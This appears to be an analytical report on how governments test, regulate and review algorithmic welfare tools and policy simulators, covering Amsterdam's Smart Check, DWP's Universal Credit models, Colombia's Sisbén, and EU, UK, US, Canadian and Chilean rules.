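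The city prepared carefully. The register lists a data protection impact assessment, a human rights assessment known as IAMA, and an ethical guide. According to an investigation by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw, carried by the Pulitzer Center, welfare officials believed they could prevent fraud while protecting people's rights, and they spent a vast amount of time and money trying.

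Testing showed that the model was biased, and the city revised it, according to a project summary from the Rainforest Journalism Fund. A common way to revise a biased model is to change the weights of its training records. In an invented example, the records cover 200 applicants born abroad, 60 of whom made incorrect claims, and 800 born in the country, 80 of whom did. The recorded error rates are 30 and 10 per cent, but the gap may exist only because caseworkers investigated the first group more thoroughly. The overall rate is 14 per cent. Analysts can give both groups this rate by counting each incorrect claim from someone born abroad as 0.47 of a record (28 ÷ 60) and each one from the other group as 1.4 records (112 ÷ 80), with smaller changes to the weights of correct claims. The model is then less likely to treat birthplace, or anything linked to it, as a sign of an incorrect claim.

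This removes only the difference the analysts chose to remove, and only from old records. If the recorded gap was real, removing it also makes the model less accurate. A new gap can also appear in live cases even if the model doesn't change. Suppose a model flags 20 per cent of applicants who have recently moved house and 5 per cent of everyone else. In the old records, a fifth of both women and men had recently moved, so the model flagged 8 per cent of each. If two-fifths of the women who apply during the pilot have recently moved, and the share of men is unchanged, the model will flag 11 per cent of women and still 8 per cent of men.

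In Amsterdam's pilot, some biases remained, including one against women, and the Rainforest Journalism Fund says this ultimately led the city to scrap the system. The investigation's French version, published by the Swiss welfare association SKOS, states that the system was neither fair nor effective in the pilot. A city might tolerate a small gap between groups in a tool that finds many more errors, at least while it tries to close the gap, but without that benefit Amsterdam had little to weigh against the harm. The register lists Smart Check as out of use since September 2023.

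Smart Check failed as an investment, but the pilot worked as a safeguard because it revealed problems on live applications that the revised model's test results had not, and the city acted on them before making the tool routine. A pilot is a good safeguard only if it sometimes stops a project. Critics of predictive systems can fairly say that a less careful city is unlikely to produce a fair model if this one could not, though one project can't show that nobody could succeed.

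But the safeguard depended on the city's willingness to stop. Amsterdam built the system, ran the pilot and judged the results. Outsiders could examine the evidence in detail only after a public records request, when the city released several versions of the model and data on how it had assessed real applicants. That disclosure was unusually generous, but the register entry leaves the start date blank and gives a shared email address as its contact, so a resident could not tell from it how long the tool had been in use or who had answered for it.

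It is also unclear whether ending the pilot left Amsterdam's applicants better off. Caseworkers still decide which applications to investigate, and they may also be biased. A city that stops using a model because it is unfair has good reason to keep measuring its caseworkers' choices the same way it measured the model's.

### What the UK's advances model has saved

Unlike Amsterdam, DWP kept its model for Universal Credit advances in use while retraining it to deal with uneven results between groups. This is easier to defend than it would have been in Amsterdam, because DWP's model clearly beat random selection and a wrongly flagged claimant typically waits only one extra day.

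The savings are small, though. On 4 December 2025, the Public Accounts Committee questioned DWP's permanent secretary, Sir Peter Schofield (*Tackling fraud and error in benefit expenditure 2024-25*, 2025). In a letter to the committee that month, DWP wrote that the model had directly saved less than £5.0 million over three years. Staff had rejected around 7,000 requests that the model identified as high-risk, which is about 2,300 a year, or one for every 600 advances that DWP paid in 2024–25.

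The model accounts for only part of this. If it is three times as effective as random selection, staff who checked the same number of requests at random would have rejected about 2,300 over the three years. The model would then have added about 4,700 rejections and less than £3.4 million, before subtracting the cost of building and running it. This assumes that the ratio, which DWP measured in 2024–25, held for the whole period.

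DWP argues in the same letter that its wider improvements to controls have indirectly prevented a much larger amount of advance fraud. That may well be true, but those improvements include more than the model, so the fraud they prevented is weak evidence for keeping the model.

DWP's public record of the model withholds the scale of its use, but the committee's MPs asked for the number of rejections and got it in the letter. To judge the burden on honest claimants, they would also need to know how many flagged requests staff went on to approve. Over the three years, 21,000 people waited needlessly if staff rejected one flagged request in four, and 63,000 did if staff rejected one in ten.

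### Choosing Universal Credit claims for review

A model that selects existing claims for review could affect people more seriously. The Welfare Benefits Unit's *Targeted Case Review* explains that DWP uses these reviews to check whether people are getting the correct amount of Universal Credit. A review may find overpayment, underpayment or fraud. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (November 2026) reported that DWP was testing an AI model to identify claims for review and had said staff would make all the decisions.

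Four weeks earlier, DWP had given Parliament an answer that could easily lead a reader to think no such model was coming. The Conservative MP Ben Spencer had asked how many claims AI or machine-learning models had referred for investigation each year since 2023, how many of those referrals officials had upheld, and how the results varied by protected characteristic, such as age or disability. DWP replied, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), that it does not use such models "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation", and it gave no figures.

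The reply is consistent with the test because a case review checks accuracy and is not a fraud investigation, though it can uncover fraud, and any referral goes through a member of staff. The answer excludes the advances model for a similar reason. But Spencer's question about protected characteristics matters as much for reviews as for investigations, and DWP could have answered it for advances, at least on age. To get figures on the new model, MPs will have to ask about reviews.

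Selecting someone for review is also a decision, even if staff make all the later ones, and it has consequences even when the claim is correct. Disability News Service's *DWP destroyed my life, says disabled woman repeatedly forced through universal credit* (2026) reports the account of a claimant whom DWP reviewed repeatedly, although it knew of her history of suicidal thoughts. Whatever led DWP to select her, a pilot that counted only the errors it found would record the review of a correct claim like hers as a few hours of staff time. A model that scores claims regularly could send the same person for review again and again if the same circumstances keep producing a high score. A pilot could measure this by counting repeat selections, and officials could limit it by excluding recently cleared claims for a fixed period.

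A fair test would also hide from reviewers why each claim was selected, as DWP does for advances. It would include both claims chosen by the department's present method and claims chosen at random.

DWP has strong reasons to want a good result. It told Parliament that it had committed to gross savings of £14.6 billion from work on fraud, error and debt by the end of 2030–31, partly by extending Targeted Case Reviews. The National Audit Office's *DWP's approach to innovation* also describes an ambition to lead in public service innovation. Both make it more important that DWP publishes the test's size, comparison group and stopping rule before the results arrive, though neither makes the test unsound. Figures given to a committee can also need checking. After the December 2025 session, DWP sent a letter, *Public Accounts Committee Oral Evidence Session* (2025), to correct a statement about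 extending case reviews to Pension Credit at a cost of £60 million to £70 million a year.

The Administrative Fairness Lab at York Law School, working with the Welfare Benefits Unit, has studied the rollout of the reviews and claimants' experiences over two years, and published proposals for a fairer process in September 2026. Outside research like this can supply information that DWP's own records are likely to miss, such as how claimants experience a review.

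### Colombia's household classification in routine use

Since 1995, Colombia has used Sisbén, which classifies households by living conditions and income, to target subsidised healthcare and social programmes, so problems with it routinely affect people. DWP's models send a claim to a member of staff, who may clear it. But a household that Sisbén puts in the wrong category may never qualify, and there may be no claim for anyone to review.

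Amnesty International, which criticised Sisbén's opaque algorithms in December 2026, also analysed why two cash programmes, Colombia Mayor for older people and Renta Ciudadana, fail to reach many who could receive them. Rodríguez Rincón (2026) describes this analysis in the El Espectador article *Sisbén*. In a press release that Tolerance.ca's *Colombie. Le ciblage automatisé et les lacunes du système de protection sociale* (2026) reproduces in part, Amnesty points to other structural problems besides the algorithm.

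These causes are hard to separate. AIR's *Equity and Cash Transfers in Brazil Colombia Mexico Colombia Case Study* (2025) measures coverage of eligible people separately from coverage of poor people. It also distinguishes design faults, such as those in the targeting tool, from implementation faults, such as poor data and obstacles to enrolment. In an invented example, officials survey 900 of 1,000 poor households, the algorithm classifies 720 of those as eligible, and the budget pays for 480.

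| | Present algorithm | Algorithm without errors |
|---|---:|---:|
| Poor households | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Surveyed | 900 | 900 |
| Classified as eligible | 720 | 900 |
| Paid | 480 | 480 |
| Share of eligible households paid | 67% | 53% |
| Share of poor households paid | 48% | 48% |

A perfect algorithm would make the choice among poor households fairer but would not help more of them, because the budget stays the same. The share of eligible households that get paid would fall, so an official who watched only that figure would think the system had become worse. Under either algorithm, officials could not find the problem in the payment records, because the 480 households listed there were all entitled to their money, so someone has to look for the other 520.

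Households that think Sisbén has misclassified them have long had trouble getting their classification corrected. In a submission to the UN expert on extreme poverty, Privacy International and the Colombian digital rights group Karisma wrote that people could not count on being surveyed or having their information updated and corrected. They cited Constitutional Court ruling T-231-01, which found that people lacked adequate means to challenge their classification. They asked for independent audits of the algorithm, clear ways to correct data, and a right to object to automated decisions. An audit might find a faulty formula, but a family whose record still lists a job that someone lost last year would need a working correction process.

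The government plans to start gradually replacing Sisbén on 31 December 2027 with a Universal Income Registry (RUI), which will exchange data with other government systems and update continuously. This could fix many out-of-date records, but it could also change a household's classification when nobody in the household has done anything. *Más de 119.000 hogares de Antioquia tienen nueva clasificación del Sisbén* (Yepes Vidal, 2026) reports that the transition had already given more than 119,000 households in Antioquia a new classification, which worried many of them. The region's planning director explained the changes and said an adjustment period would run until July 2027.

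People also seem unsure what counts toward their score. Noticias RCN's *¿Tener Nequi o Daviplata sube el puntaje del RUI?* (2026) reports the national planning department's explanation of whether having a mobile wallet raises a household's score. A family that believes it does might close an account it needs, whether or not it is right.

If the old classifications still decide who gets paid during the adjustment period, Colombia could use that period as a silent run. Officials could visit random samples of households whose category has changed and households whose category has not, and find out which system describes them better. They could then correct the registry before anyone loses a payment because of it. President Abelardo de la Espriella took office in August after promising to modernise and shrink the state, Acento reports. If the government cuts budgets while switching registries,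 families who lose support will find it hard to tell whether the cause was a data error or a budget cut.

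## What the law requires before and after a system goes live

A legal duty to test, explain or disclose a model usually applies because the model influences a decision about a particular person, uses personal data, or is used by a public body. For example, a government might run a proposed £20 benefit cut through a simulator, using household records to estimate the saving and the rise in poverty. It might also use a score to rank current claimants, with caseworkers reviewing the claims that score highest. Most rules written for government algorithms apply only to the score, even though the simulator may influence the income of far more people.

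### What counts as high-risk in the EU

The EU's AI Act, a 2024 regulation, sets extensive requirements for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. Annex III lists high-risk uses, and point 5(a) covers systems that public authorities use to evaluate whether people are eligible for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim those benefits.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) begin with whether the software is an AI system and what it is for. A conventional microsimulation is probably not an AI system, because the Act's definition requires a system to infer how to produce its outputs, and the preamble excludes software that only carries out rules written by people. A simulator that used machine learning or a language model to predict behaviour would count as AI, but it would still fall outside point 5(a)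 if it did not evaluate anyone's eligibility.

The European Commission's page of worked examples, *Essential Services*, does not include a policy simulator under benefits. The closest example is life insurance software that simulates the impact of a new product before launch. This software is not high-risk because it does not evaluate any individual's risk, even though it may influence which products and prices people are later offered. The same reasoning applies to software that simulates a benefit cut.

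The score is high-risk. One of the Commission's examples is a system that flags benefit applications for possible fraud and leaves the assessment to a caseworker. It counts as high-risk because a flag can lead to scrutiny, delay, suspension or refusal. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains that human involvement does not change the classification under the draft guidelines. The example concerns new applications, but the Commission's introduction to the category also mentions checks on whether existing beneficiaries are entitled to their payments. The Act exempts some tools that do narrow tasks, such as translating an application, but not tools that profile people, as a risk score does. The guidelines are a draft and would not bind courts, but on this point they closely follow the wording of the Act.

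The developer of a high-risk system must manage its risks, control the quality of its data, document how it works, allow for human oversight and achieve an appropriate level of accuracy. A ministry that builds its own score has both these duties and those of a user.

As a user, the agency must also carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before first use. The assessment must describe how and how often the agency will use the system, which groups it is likely to affect, what harm they might suffer, how staff will oversee it, and what will happen if things go wrong, including how people can complain. The agency must then notify a regulator of the results. The assessment does not have to show that the score finds more errors than caseworkers do. Amsterdam's Smart Check had a human rights assessment, but its remaining bias became apparent only in the live pilot.

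### The new start date

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the date for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027. The stated reason is that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The regulation also simplifies the impact assessment by letting a public body reuse relevant parts of its data protection assessment.

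The high-risk rules apply to systems already in service on the new date only if their design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A ministry that starts using a score in November 2027 could therefore run it unchanged for more than two and a half years before the high-risk rules apply. If it waited until January 2028, it would have to comply from the first day. This gives ministries an incentive to deploy early, even though the law is meant to encourage care.

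### Testing before use

The AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a system goes on the market or into service. It therefore does not cover a backtest, though data protection law still applies. The Act also excludes systems built and used solely for scientific research. That exclusion might cover a university's simulator, but a ministry that uses a simulator to design a cut is doing more than research.

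The Act covers testing in real-world conditions. A live pilot clearly counts as such testing, but a silent run is harder to classify because nobody acts on the scores. Developers may test high-risk systems in real conditions before putting them into service, alone or with a future user. They must submit a plan for a regulator's approval and finish within six months, with one possible extension of up to six more. They also need informed consent from the people they test the system on, unless the test is for law enforcement and asking for consent would make the test impossible.

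Consent is a problem when testing a score meant to find incorrect claims, because people with incorrect claims may be less likely to take part. Suppose 200 of 10,000 claims are incorrect. If 90 per cent of people with correct claims agree to take part, but only half of those with incorrect claims do, the test will contain 100 incorrect claims out of 8,920. The error rate drops from 2 to 1.1 per cent, and officials will probably underestimate how useful the score would be in practice. A department could avoid this by treating the pilot as ordinary use, but from December 2027 it would first have to meet the high-risk requirements.

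### Is a social digital twin high-risk?

In the reasons attached to their draft resolution in the Cámara de Diputados de la Nación, five Argentine deputies describe their government's planned social digital twin as high-risk under the AI Act because, they say, it would influence public decisions affecting fundamental rights, process sensitive data on a massive scale, and rely on opaque models. These are reasonable worries, but none is the test in point 5(a). The ministry described the twin as a tool for designing policies with anonymous data, which would not be high-risk under that entry. The twin would be high-risk if officials used it to evaluate who should receive or lose a benefit. The deputies could not have known how it would be used, since their own questions asked whether it would profile people. The Act also doesn't bind an Argentine ministry whose system is used only in Argentina,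 and the deputies cite it as a standard to follow.

They add that the twin might count as social scoring, which the Act prohibits. It would count only if it evaluated or classified people or groups by their behaviour or characteristics, and if the result led to unjustified or disproportionate treatment, or to bad treatment in an unrelated context. Dividing the population into groups to plan spending does not by itself count as social scoring.

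The deputies have a stronger argument under Argentine law, because there they rely on how data is used, whatever decisions follow. People gave the state their details to pay taxes or draw a pension. The deputies argue that combining these records for another purpose restricts a constitutional right, so Congress has to authorise it by law. If they are right, any simulator that used personal records would need such a law, even if it never scored anyone. They cite a 1983 ruling by Germany's Constitutional Court on the national census. The court accepted most of the census but struck down a rule that let officials use people's answers to correct local population registers, so the ruling also supports keeping statistics strictly separate from decisions about individuals.

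### Personal data and automated decisions

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to both tools if the records can be traced to people. It therefore covers a simulator that uses linked files with codes in place of names, but not one that uses properly anonymised survey data. If an agency applies safeguards, reusing data for statistics is not considered incompatible with the purpose for which it collected them. According to the preamble, statistical results are aggregates, and nobody may use them, or the data behind them, to support decisions about a particular person. A ministry that relied on this provision for its simulator could not lawfully pass a list of likely non-compliers to its investigators on the same basis.

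Article 22 is a stricter rule that gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions include decisions that national law authorises with suitable safeguards. The simulator makes no decisions about individuals, so Article 22 does not apply to it.

Whether it applies to the score depends partly on the SCHUFA case, which the EU Court of Justice decided in December 2023. SCHUFA is a German company that calculates credit scores. After a lender refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. The company argued that it only supplied a number and the lender made the decision. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. Otherwise nobody would have to explain the result, because the lender would not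 know how the score worked and the company would say it had decided nothing.

The SCHUFA ruling makes it harder for a benefit department to argue that its score only informs a decision someone else makes. But a caseworker who reviews the evidence without seeing the score, as at DWP, is probably not drawing strongly on it when deciding the claim. The selection for review is still fully automated, so it matters whether being selected has a significant effect on the claimant. Suspending someone's income during the review probably does, and repeated selection might, but a one-day wait probably does not. The court has not settled this for benefit reviews.

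The ruling does not bind UK courts, because it came after Brexit. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has also replaced the UK's version of Article 22, and it allows more automated decisions as long as people can learn about them, contest them and get a human to intervene. These safeguards apply when a significant decision is made without meaningful human involvement, so whether they cover a flagged claim depends on how caseworkers review it.

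### Canada, the United States and the United Kingdom

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making is a policy that binds most federal departments. It applies to systems that help make an administrative decision about a client, or a related assessment. A simple statistical formula can count, not just AI. The directive covers a score that selects claims but not a simulator that estimates the effects of a cut. It also excludes systems in test environments. Before putting a covered system into production, a department must complete and publish an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire that assigns an impact level from I to IV. Higher levels bring stricter requirements for expert review, explanation and human involvement.

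In the United States, the White House budget office's April 2025 memorandum M-25-21 defines AI as high-impact when its output is a principal basis for decisions or actions that significantly affect, among other things, people's rights or their access to government services. Agencies must test such systems before use, assess their impact, monitor them and offer people a way to appeal. The score probably qualifies, though an agency might argue that the caseworker's judgement is the principal basis for any change to a benefit. Because the definition is not limited to decisions about individuals, it might also cover an AI simulator that an agency used as the basis for a regulation. It would not cover a conventional microsimulation, because the memorandum's definition of AI excludes systems that only follow human-defined rules.

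The memorandum exempts small, time-limited pilots from its minimum practices if the agency's chief AI officer certifies them. The EU does almost the opposite, making live tests one of the more regulated stages. The memorandum also binds only federal agencies, but states run much of the US welfare system.

UK central government departments must publish a record of any algorithmic tool that has a significant influence on decisions affecting the public. DWP has published one for its Universal Credit advances model. The policy on which tools need a record focuses on operational decisions about particular people, organisations or groups, and excludes analytical models that support broad policymaking. The difference between the two tools is therefore written into the policy, rather than being a side effect of how AI is defined.

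The equality duty is broader and applies whether or not a public authority uses a model. Section 149 of the Equality Act 2010 requires authorities to have due regard to the need to eliminate discrimination and advance equality of opportunity when they exercise their functions. In 2020 the Court of Appeal found that South Wales Police had breached the duty because it had not done enough to check whether its facial recognition software was biased by race or sex. The same reasoning would apply to a benefit score. A simulator may be one of the best ways for a department to find out how a benefit cut would affect disabled people or women, so the duty gives it a reason to run one. But a department that has properly considered the effects may still go ahead with the cut, and courts cannot strike down an Act of Parliament for a breach.

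### What 18 Chilean institutions disclosed

Disclosure rules are of little use if public bodies cannot produce the documents. Chile's Transparency Council (Consejo para la Transparencia), which oversees the country's freedom of information law, recommended in 2024 that public bodies publish details of systems that make decisions, or help someone make them, when those decisions result in an administrative act. In September 2025 the council posed as an ordinary member of the public and sent requests to 18 institutions that seemed, from earlier documents, to use such systems for benefits or services. Its *Evaluación Transparencia Algorítmica* (2026) describes the replies.

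Of the 18 institutions, ten reported a total of 14 systems, one of which was no longer in use. Of the other eight, four said they had none and one, the agricultural development institute, did not know whether it had any. Six of the 18 broke the rules on access to information, five by answering incompletely and one by answering late.

The Council asked each institution for any reports on its system's results, progress or audits. The answers were:

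| Reply | Institutions | Systems |
|---|---:|---:|
| Had reports | 4 | 5 |
| Said there were none | 5 | 7 |
| Did not provide the information | 2 | 2 |

The first column adds up to 11 because the social security institute had a report for one of its systems but not for the other two. Since a progress report was enough to count, fewer than five systems may actually have been audited. Two institutions partly refused to explain how their systems worked, saying this would interfere with their supervisory work. One of the refusals concerned a model that helps handle complaints about sick leave.

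The science ministry's undersecretariat said it had no documents on the design, development or operation of its system, because the minister's office that developed it had left in March 2022. The system was apparently still in use, but nobody at the undersecretariat could explain how it was built, which left an almost complete gap in accountability.

Of the nine institutions with systems in use, only three published details as the Council had recommended. One was the social evaluation undersecretariat, whose algorithm for classifying households is used in 21 programmes and procedures, including school meals and scholarships. The sample is small and the Council chose it deliberately, so the figures do not describe the Chilean state as a whole. Radio Nuevo Mundo's *CPLT detecta brechas de información en sistemas automatizados y semiautomatizados del Estado* (2026) quotes the Council's president,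 Natalia González, who welcomed the use of technology but said it must be understandable and open to review.

The Council's definition would not cover a simulator behind a bill, because a bill is not an administrative act. A decree is one, so the definition might cover a simulator behind a cut made by decree. Chile's general transparency law could also apply. The Council notes in its recommendations (Consejo para la Transparencia, 2024) that this law makes public the grounds for official acts and the documents that directly support them. Such laws can work even when software only follows fixed rules. The Council cites Spain, where the courts ordered the government to give access to Bosco, the program that allocates help with electricity bills.

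### Why the simulator escapes

The table sets the two tools side by side.

| Rules | What triggers them | Simulator for a cut | Score for reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | A listed use of AI | Outside | Covered from December 2027 |
| GDPR | Personal data | Covered unless the data are anonymous | Covered |
| GDPR, Article 22 | A significant, solely automated decision about a person | Outside | Covered if selection has a significant effect |
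| Canada's directive | A decision about a client, or a related assessment | Outside | Covered |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | AI as a principal basis for decisions with significant effects | Outside if it only follows fixed rules | Probably covered |
| UK transparency records | Influence on operational decisions | Outside | Covered |
| UK equality duty | Any public function | Covered | Covered |
| Chile's recommendations | A decision that ends in an administrative act | Outside for a bill, arguable for a decree | Covered |

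Laws cover the simulator only if they apply to personal data or to everything a public body does. Nearly all the duties to test a model, assess its impact or explain it to the people affected exclude the simulator.

There is a good argument for much of this difference. If a score wrongly flags a claimant, the claimant can produce a payslip to show that the claim is correct. A family that loses £20 a week under a new rule has no such fact to prove, because its complaint is that the rule is bad. If a tribunal upheld that complaint, it would be replacing the legislature's choice with its own.

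The US Supreme Court made a similar argument in 1915, in *Bi-Metallic Investment Co. v. State Board of Equalization*. Colorado had raised the taxable value of all property in Denver by 40 per cent, and an owner complained of not getting a hearing. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that when a rule applies to more than a few people, it is impractical to give each of them a direct say, and that they are protected by their power over those who make the rule. He distinguished this from an earlier case in which officials had assessed a small number of owners individually.

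That protection is weaker for people with little political influence, and benefit claimants are often among them. It is also weaker when ministers make a cut through regulations, which the UK Parliament can reject but usually cannot amend. Holmes's argument about hearings explains why 700,000 families should not each be able to appeal against a forecast, but not why a department should be able to keep the forecast's assumptions from the legislators who are supposed to protect those families. When MPs asked in May 2025 for poverty estimates with and without an earlier planned cut in the baseline, none of the rules in the table clearly obliged DWP to produce them.

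## Who reviews the model, and what stronger review would take

Few legal duties apply to a policy simulator, so most checks on one come from professional guidance, budget rules or political pressure. The people closest to a model can see all of it, but they usually work for the department that wants the result. More independent reviewers tend to see less, and to see it later. In the UK, the main reviewers are:

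| Reviewer | What they see | When | What they can compel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second analyst in the department (the assurer) | Data, code and assumptions | Before use | Corrections, if senior officials back them |
| Accounting officer, the department's top official for spending | Summaries of the checks | Before use, and for the annual report | Checks on any model in the department |
| Treasury | Outputs and main assumptions, rarely the model | Budgets and spending reviews | Changes, by withholding money |
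| Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) | Notes on each costing, and answers to its questions | The weeks before a Budget | Information, but not a change of policy |
| National Audit Office (NAO) | Documents it reasonably needs | Usually after the decision | Access, but not changes to a model |
| Parliamentary committee | Published figures and witnesses' evidence | During a bill or afterwards | Evidence from officials, but in practice not a new scenario |
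| Outside researchers | Published results and open models | Any time | Some documents, through freedom of information law |

### From a failed rail franchise to the AQuA Book

The present system grew out of a rail competition that collapsed in 2012. Companies were bidding to run trains on the West Coast main line, and the Department for Transport used a model to calculate how large a financial guarantee each had to provide. *Lessons for the private sector*, a set of slides from the accountants' body ICAEW, reproduces findings that flaws and inconsistencies in the calculations made the guarantee substantially too low, and that the department's quality assurance was inadequate for such an important model.

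Sir Nicholas Macpherson, then the Treasury's most senior official, reviewed models across government in response. For HM Treasury's *Review of quality assurance of Government analytical models* (2013), departments identified just under 500 "business-critical" models, such as those that drive major funding decisions or could cause serious damage if wrong. About 19 per cent were policy simulations. Every model had been tested by its developers or reviewed by colleagues, but only about a third had been audited in any form, most often those for science, procurement or estimating future liabilities.

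The Macpherson review recommended that every model have a single senior owner throughout its life. It also recommended that advice based on a model explain what checks officials had made, or say that there had been no time for proper checks. Several organisations told the review that analysts must be able to say no when others give a result more weight than the model can justify.

The AQuA Book followed in 2015. In the 2025 edition, the Government Analysis Function requires independent assurance for all analysis, with more independence for riskier work. A colleague's check may be enough for simple work, while complex and risky work may need an external audit. Analysts should keep a log of each assumption, its effect, who made it and who signed it off. If DWP published such a log, MPs could see who chose the baseline for a poverty estimate and why. Urgent work can skip some of the steps.

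The assurer must be independent of the analyst, but not of the commissioner, who requests the work. One department can therefore request an estimate, produce it, check it and accept it as fit for purpose without breaking the rules.

The AQuA Book praises the Department for Education for its response to an error in schools' funding allocations for 2024–25. The department ran an internal review, then commissioned and published an external one. An error in a poverty estimate is less likely to prompt this kind of review because, unlike a wrong allocation in a school's budget, it may never be noticed.

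### What auditors found in 2022

Nine years after Macpherson's review, departments had guidance but applied it unevenly. The National Audit Office's *Financial modelling in government* (2022) drew on a survey of 17 departments and 12 case studies in four of them, including DWP. The 17 departments had 962 business-critical models, not counting those of their agencies. That total is not directly comparable with Macpherson's figure, because departments used at least six definitions of the term.

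In all the DWP case studies, the second reviewer worked in the same team as the model's analysts. Some teams kept the reviewer's job separate from the analysts' and others did not. Reviews within a team can miss errors. When the NAO audited one department's 2020–21 accounts, it found errors of £800 million and £45 million in two forecasting models. The modelling teams had reviewed the calculations, but nobody independent had checked them before the audit.

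Departments told the NAO that they lacked people with the right skills and that poor documentation made models hard for newcomers to follow. Some had partly solved these problems. HM Revenue and Customs had a team that independently reviewed a few important models each year, and DWP had rebuilt some models in more widely available software so that more staff could work on them.

The NAO searched for public information on 75 models from the four departments and found none for 45 of them. It found outputs for 24, assumptions for 14 and details of uncertainty for only four. None of the models themselves was public, although transparency should be the norm under the Treasury's own rules. DWP and the Treasury had last published lists of their business-critical models in 2013.

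No single body was responsible for modelling standards across government. The Treasury had published the AQuA Book but did not consider itself responsible for maintaining it, and the working group that wrote it said the decision to revise it was someone else's. The Analysis Function has since filled part of this gap by producing the 2025 edition.

The NAO can recommend changes but not impose them, so it relies on Parliament to follow up. The Public Accounts Committee questioned the heads of the Treasury and the Analysis Function in March 2022 (*Use of evaluation and financial modelling*, 2022). In HM Treasury's *Treasury Minutes* that August, the government agreed with all of the committee's recommendations on modelling.

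The government did not always do what the committee had asked, even when it agreed. The committee wanted the Treasury to routinely require departments to provide a range of plausible outcomes. The government said it would add material on uncertainty to its standard for finance staff and to a self-assessment tool, but it described no step that would make ranges compulsory. In 2025, DWP published its welfare poverty estimates without a range. The committee had also asked for clear principles on publishing models, which the government promised for summer 2022. Diamond, the head of the Analysis Function, later wrote that this date was an error and should have been summer 2023.

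### What the OBR certifies

The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) carries out the strongest outside review of a policy before ministers announce it, but it reviews only the cost. The OBR's *Policy costings and our forecast* explains that the government's fiscal charter requires "independent scrutiny and certification" of policy costings. Departments prepare a note on the method behind each costing, and the OBR decides whether the result is reasonable and central. For its March 2025 *Economic and fiscal outlook*, published with the Spring Statement, the OBR asked for more information about, or changes to, almost all the draft costings.

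This scrutiny can affect policy. The day before the Spring Statement, Gold Radio's *Chancellor Rachel Reeves expected to announce further welfare cuts in spring statement* (2025) cited a Sky News report that the OBR had valued the welfare package at £3.4 billion rather than the £5 billion the government expected. Ministers were reportedly looking for further savings as a result.

The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) rarely withholds certification. It certified every costing in November 2023 and all but two in March 2022. A measure can still go ahead without certification. In March 2025, the government made small changes to two Universal Credit measures after the certification deadline. The OBR could not certify the new costings, but it used the government's figures in its forecast. According to the UK government's *Spring Statement 2025* (2025), the OBR did not expect final certification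 to change these costings materially. The OBR certified another welfare costing only as a provisional estimate.

Livermore (2025), a Treasury minister, told the House of Lords in *Government Departments* that the Treasury had submitted notes for all policies before the deadline. This is consistent with the OBR's account, because the policy changes came after the deadline. A deadline for documents is therefore weak protection if ministers can still change the policy.

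Nobody outside government had to certify DWP's estimate that the same package would put 250,000 more people in poverty. If a costing is wrong, the chancellor may miss a borrowing target, so the government has reason to want it checked. It has less reason to pay for an independent check on a figure that is likely to embarrass it. The OBR could not have tested a milder cut, because the law bars it from considering alternative policies.

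According to the NAO, the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) doesn't routinely see departments' models. It questions officials about the outputs, including how earlier forecasts compared with what happened. It also publishes an annual comparison of its own forecasts with outcomes. Its *Annual report and accounts 2025-26* (2026) states that the July 2025 edition of that comparison added forecasts made five years ahead, and that the OBR had significantly underestimated borrowing for 2023–24. DWP could publish a similar comparison for the caseloads and spending that its simulations predict.

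### Three conditions for simulating people

In *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy*, a position paper for an academic workshop in April 2026, Luo, Arora and Guirado set out three conditions for simulations that use language models to represent whole populations. They report no trial of the conditions in any government. They worry about misuse as well as error. A simulation of immigrants could help a government design better services for them, but it could also help a government find the most effective way to deport them.

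Stronger review first requires that officials not treat simulations of marginalised groups as neutral technical results. Historical records partly reflect past discrimination, so a model can match them and still be misleading. Once its output appears in an official document, later modellers may use it as a baseline. Luo and colleagues would therefore give such simulations no significant role in a decision unless developers have checked the model against the group's own account of its experience, worked with the group to produce its calibration data, and stated what the model cannot capture. Otherwise, the simulation should cover only people for whom validation is feasible, with a prominent note in the policy record of who is missing.

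Leaving people out could do more harm than simulating them badly. A simulation of a disability benefit cut is useless without disabled people. If it left out only the groups whose results are hardest to validate, the total would omit their losses. A rough estimate with a wide range seems better, as long as officials explain why the range is wide.

The second condition is participation. The people a model represents should help choose the scenarios, outcomes and behavioural assumptions before developers build it. They should also get the results in plain language and have a formal chance to contest the interpretation before officials use the results. Luo and colleagues don't think asking for comments on a finished simulation is enough.

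Earlier projects provide some support for this. Social workers in Catalonia pointed out that they considered things their assessment form left out, which a programmer could not have learned from the form. But Luo and colleagues go too far when they also say that any divergence between a model's output and a community's reports is a failure of the model. In the UK's household survey, some people do not mention benefits that DWP's records show they receive, and in those cases the records are the better evidence.

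Full participation would probably take months, but DWP revised its welfare estimates in about a week in the summer of 2025. A department could avoid this delay by paying a standing panel of claimants to review assumptions it uses repeatedly, such as how many people will claim a benefit. The panel would not need to see anyone's records. Its members might be unrepresentative, though, and a department that ignored their objections could still say it had consulted them.

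The third condition is accountability. The official record should name who commissioned the simulation, who chose the scenarios and who validated it. The commissioner should not control the validation, and affected people should have a clear way to contest how officials use the results. This last requirement is the hardest to apply to a benefit reform, which may affect millions of people. A parliamentary committee could instead have the right to demand another run with a different baseline, which would take little extra work once the model exists. With that right, MPs would have had an answer in May 2025.

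### Taking validation away from the commissioner

The AQuA Book lets the same department commission, produce and check an estimate. Independent validation would close that gap, but the main obstacle is a shortage of reviewers. If a full audit took two people ten weeks (an invented figure), auditing the roughly 95 policy simulations in Macpherson's count would take 1,900 person-weeks, or about five years for eight reviewers.

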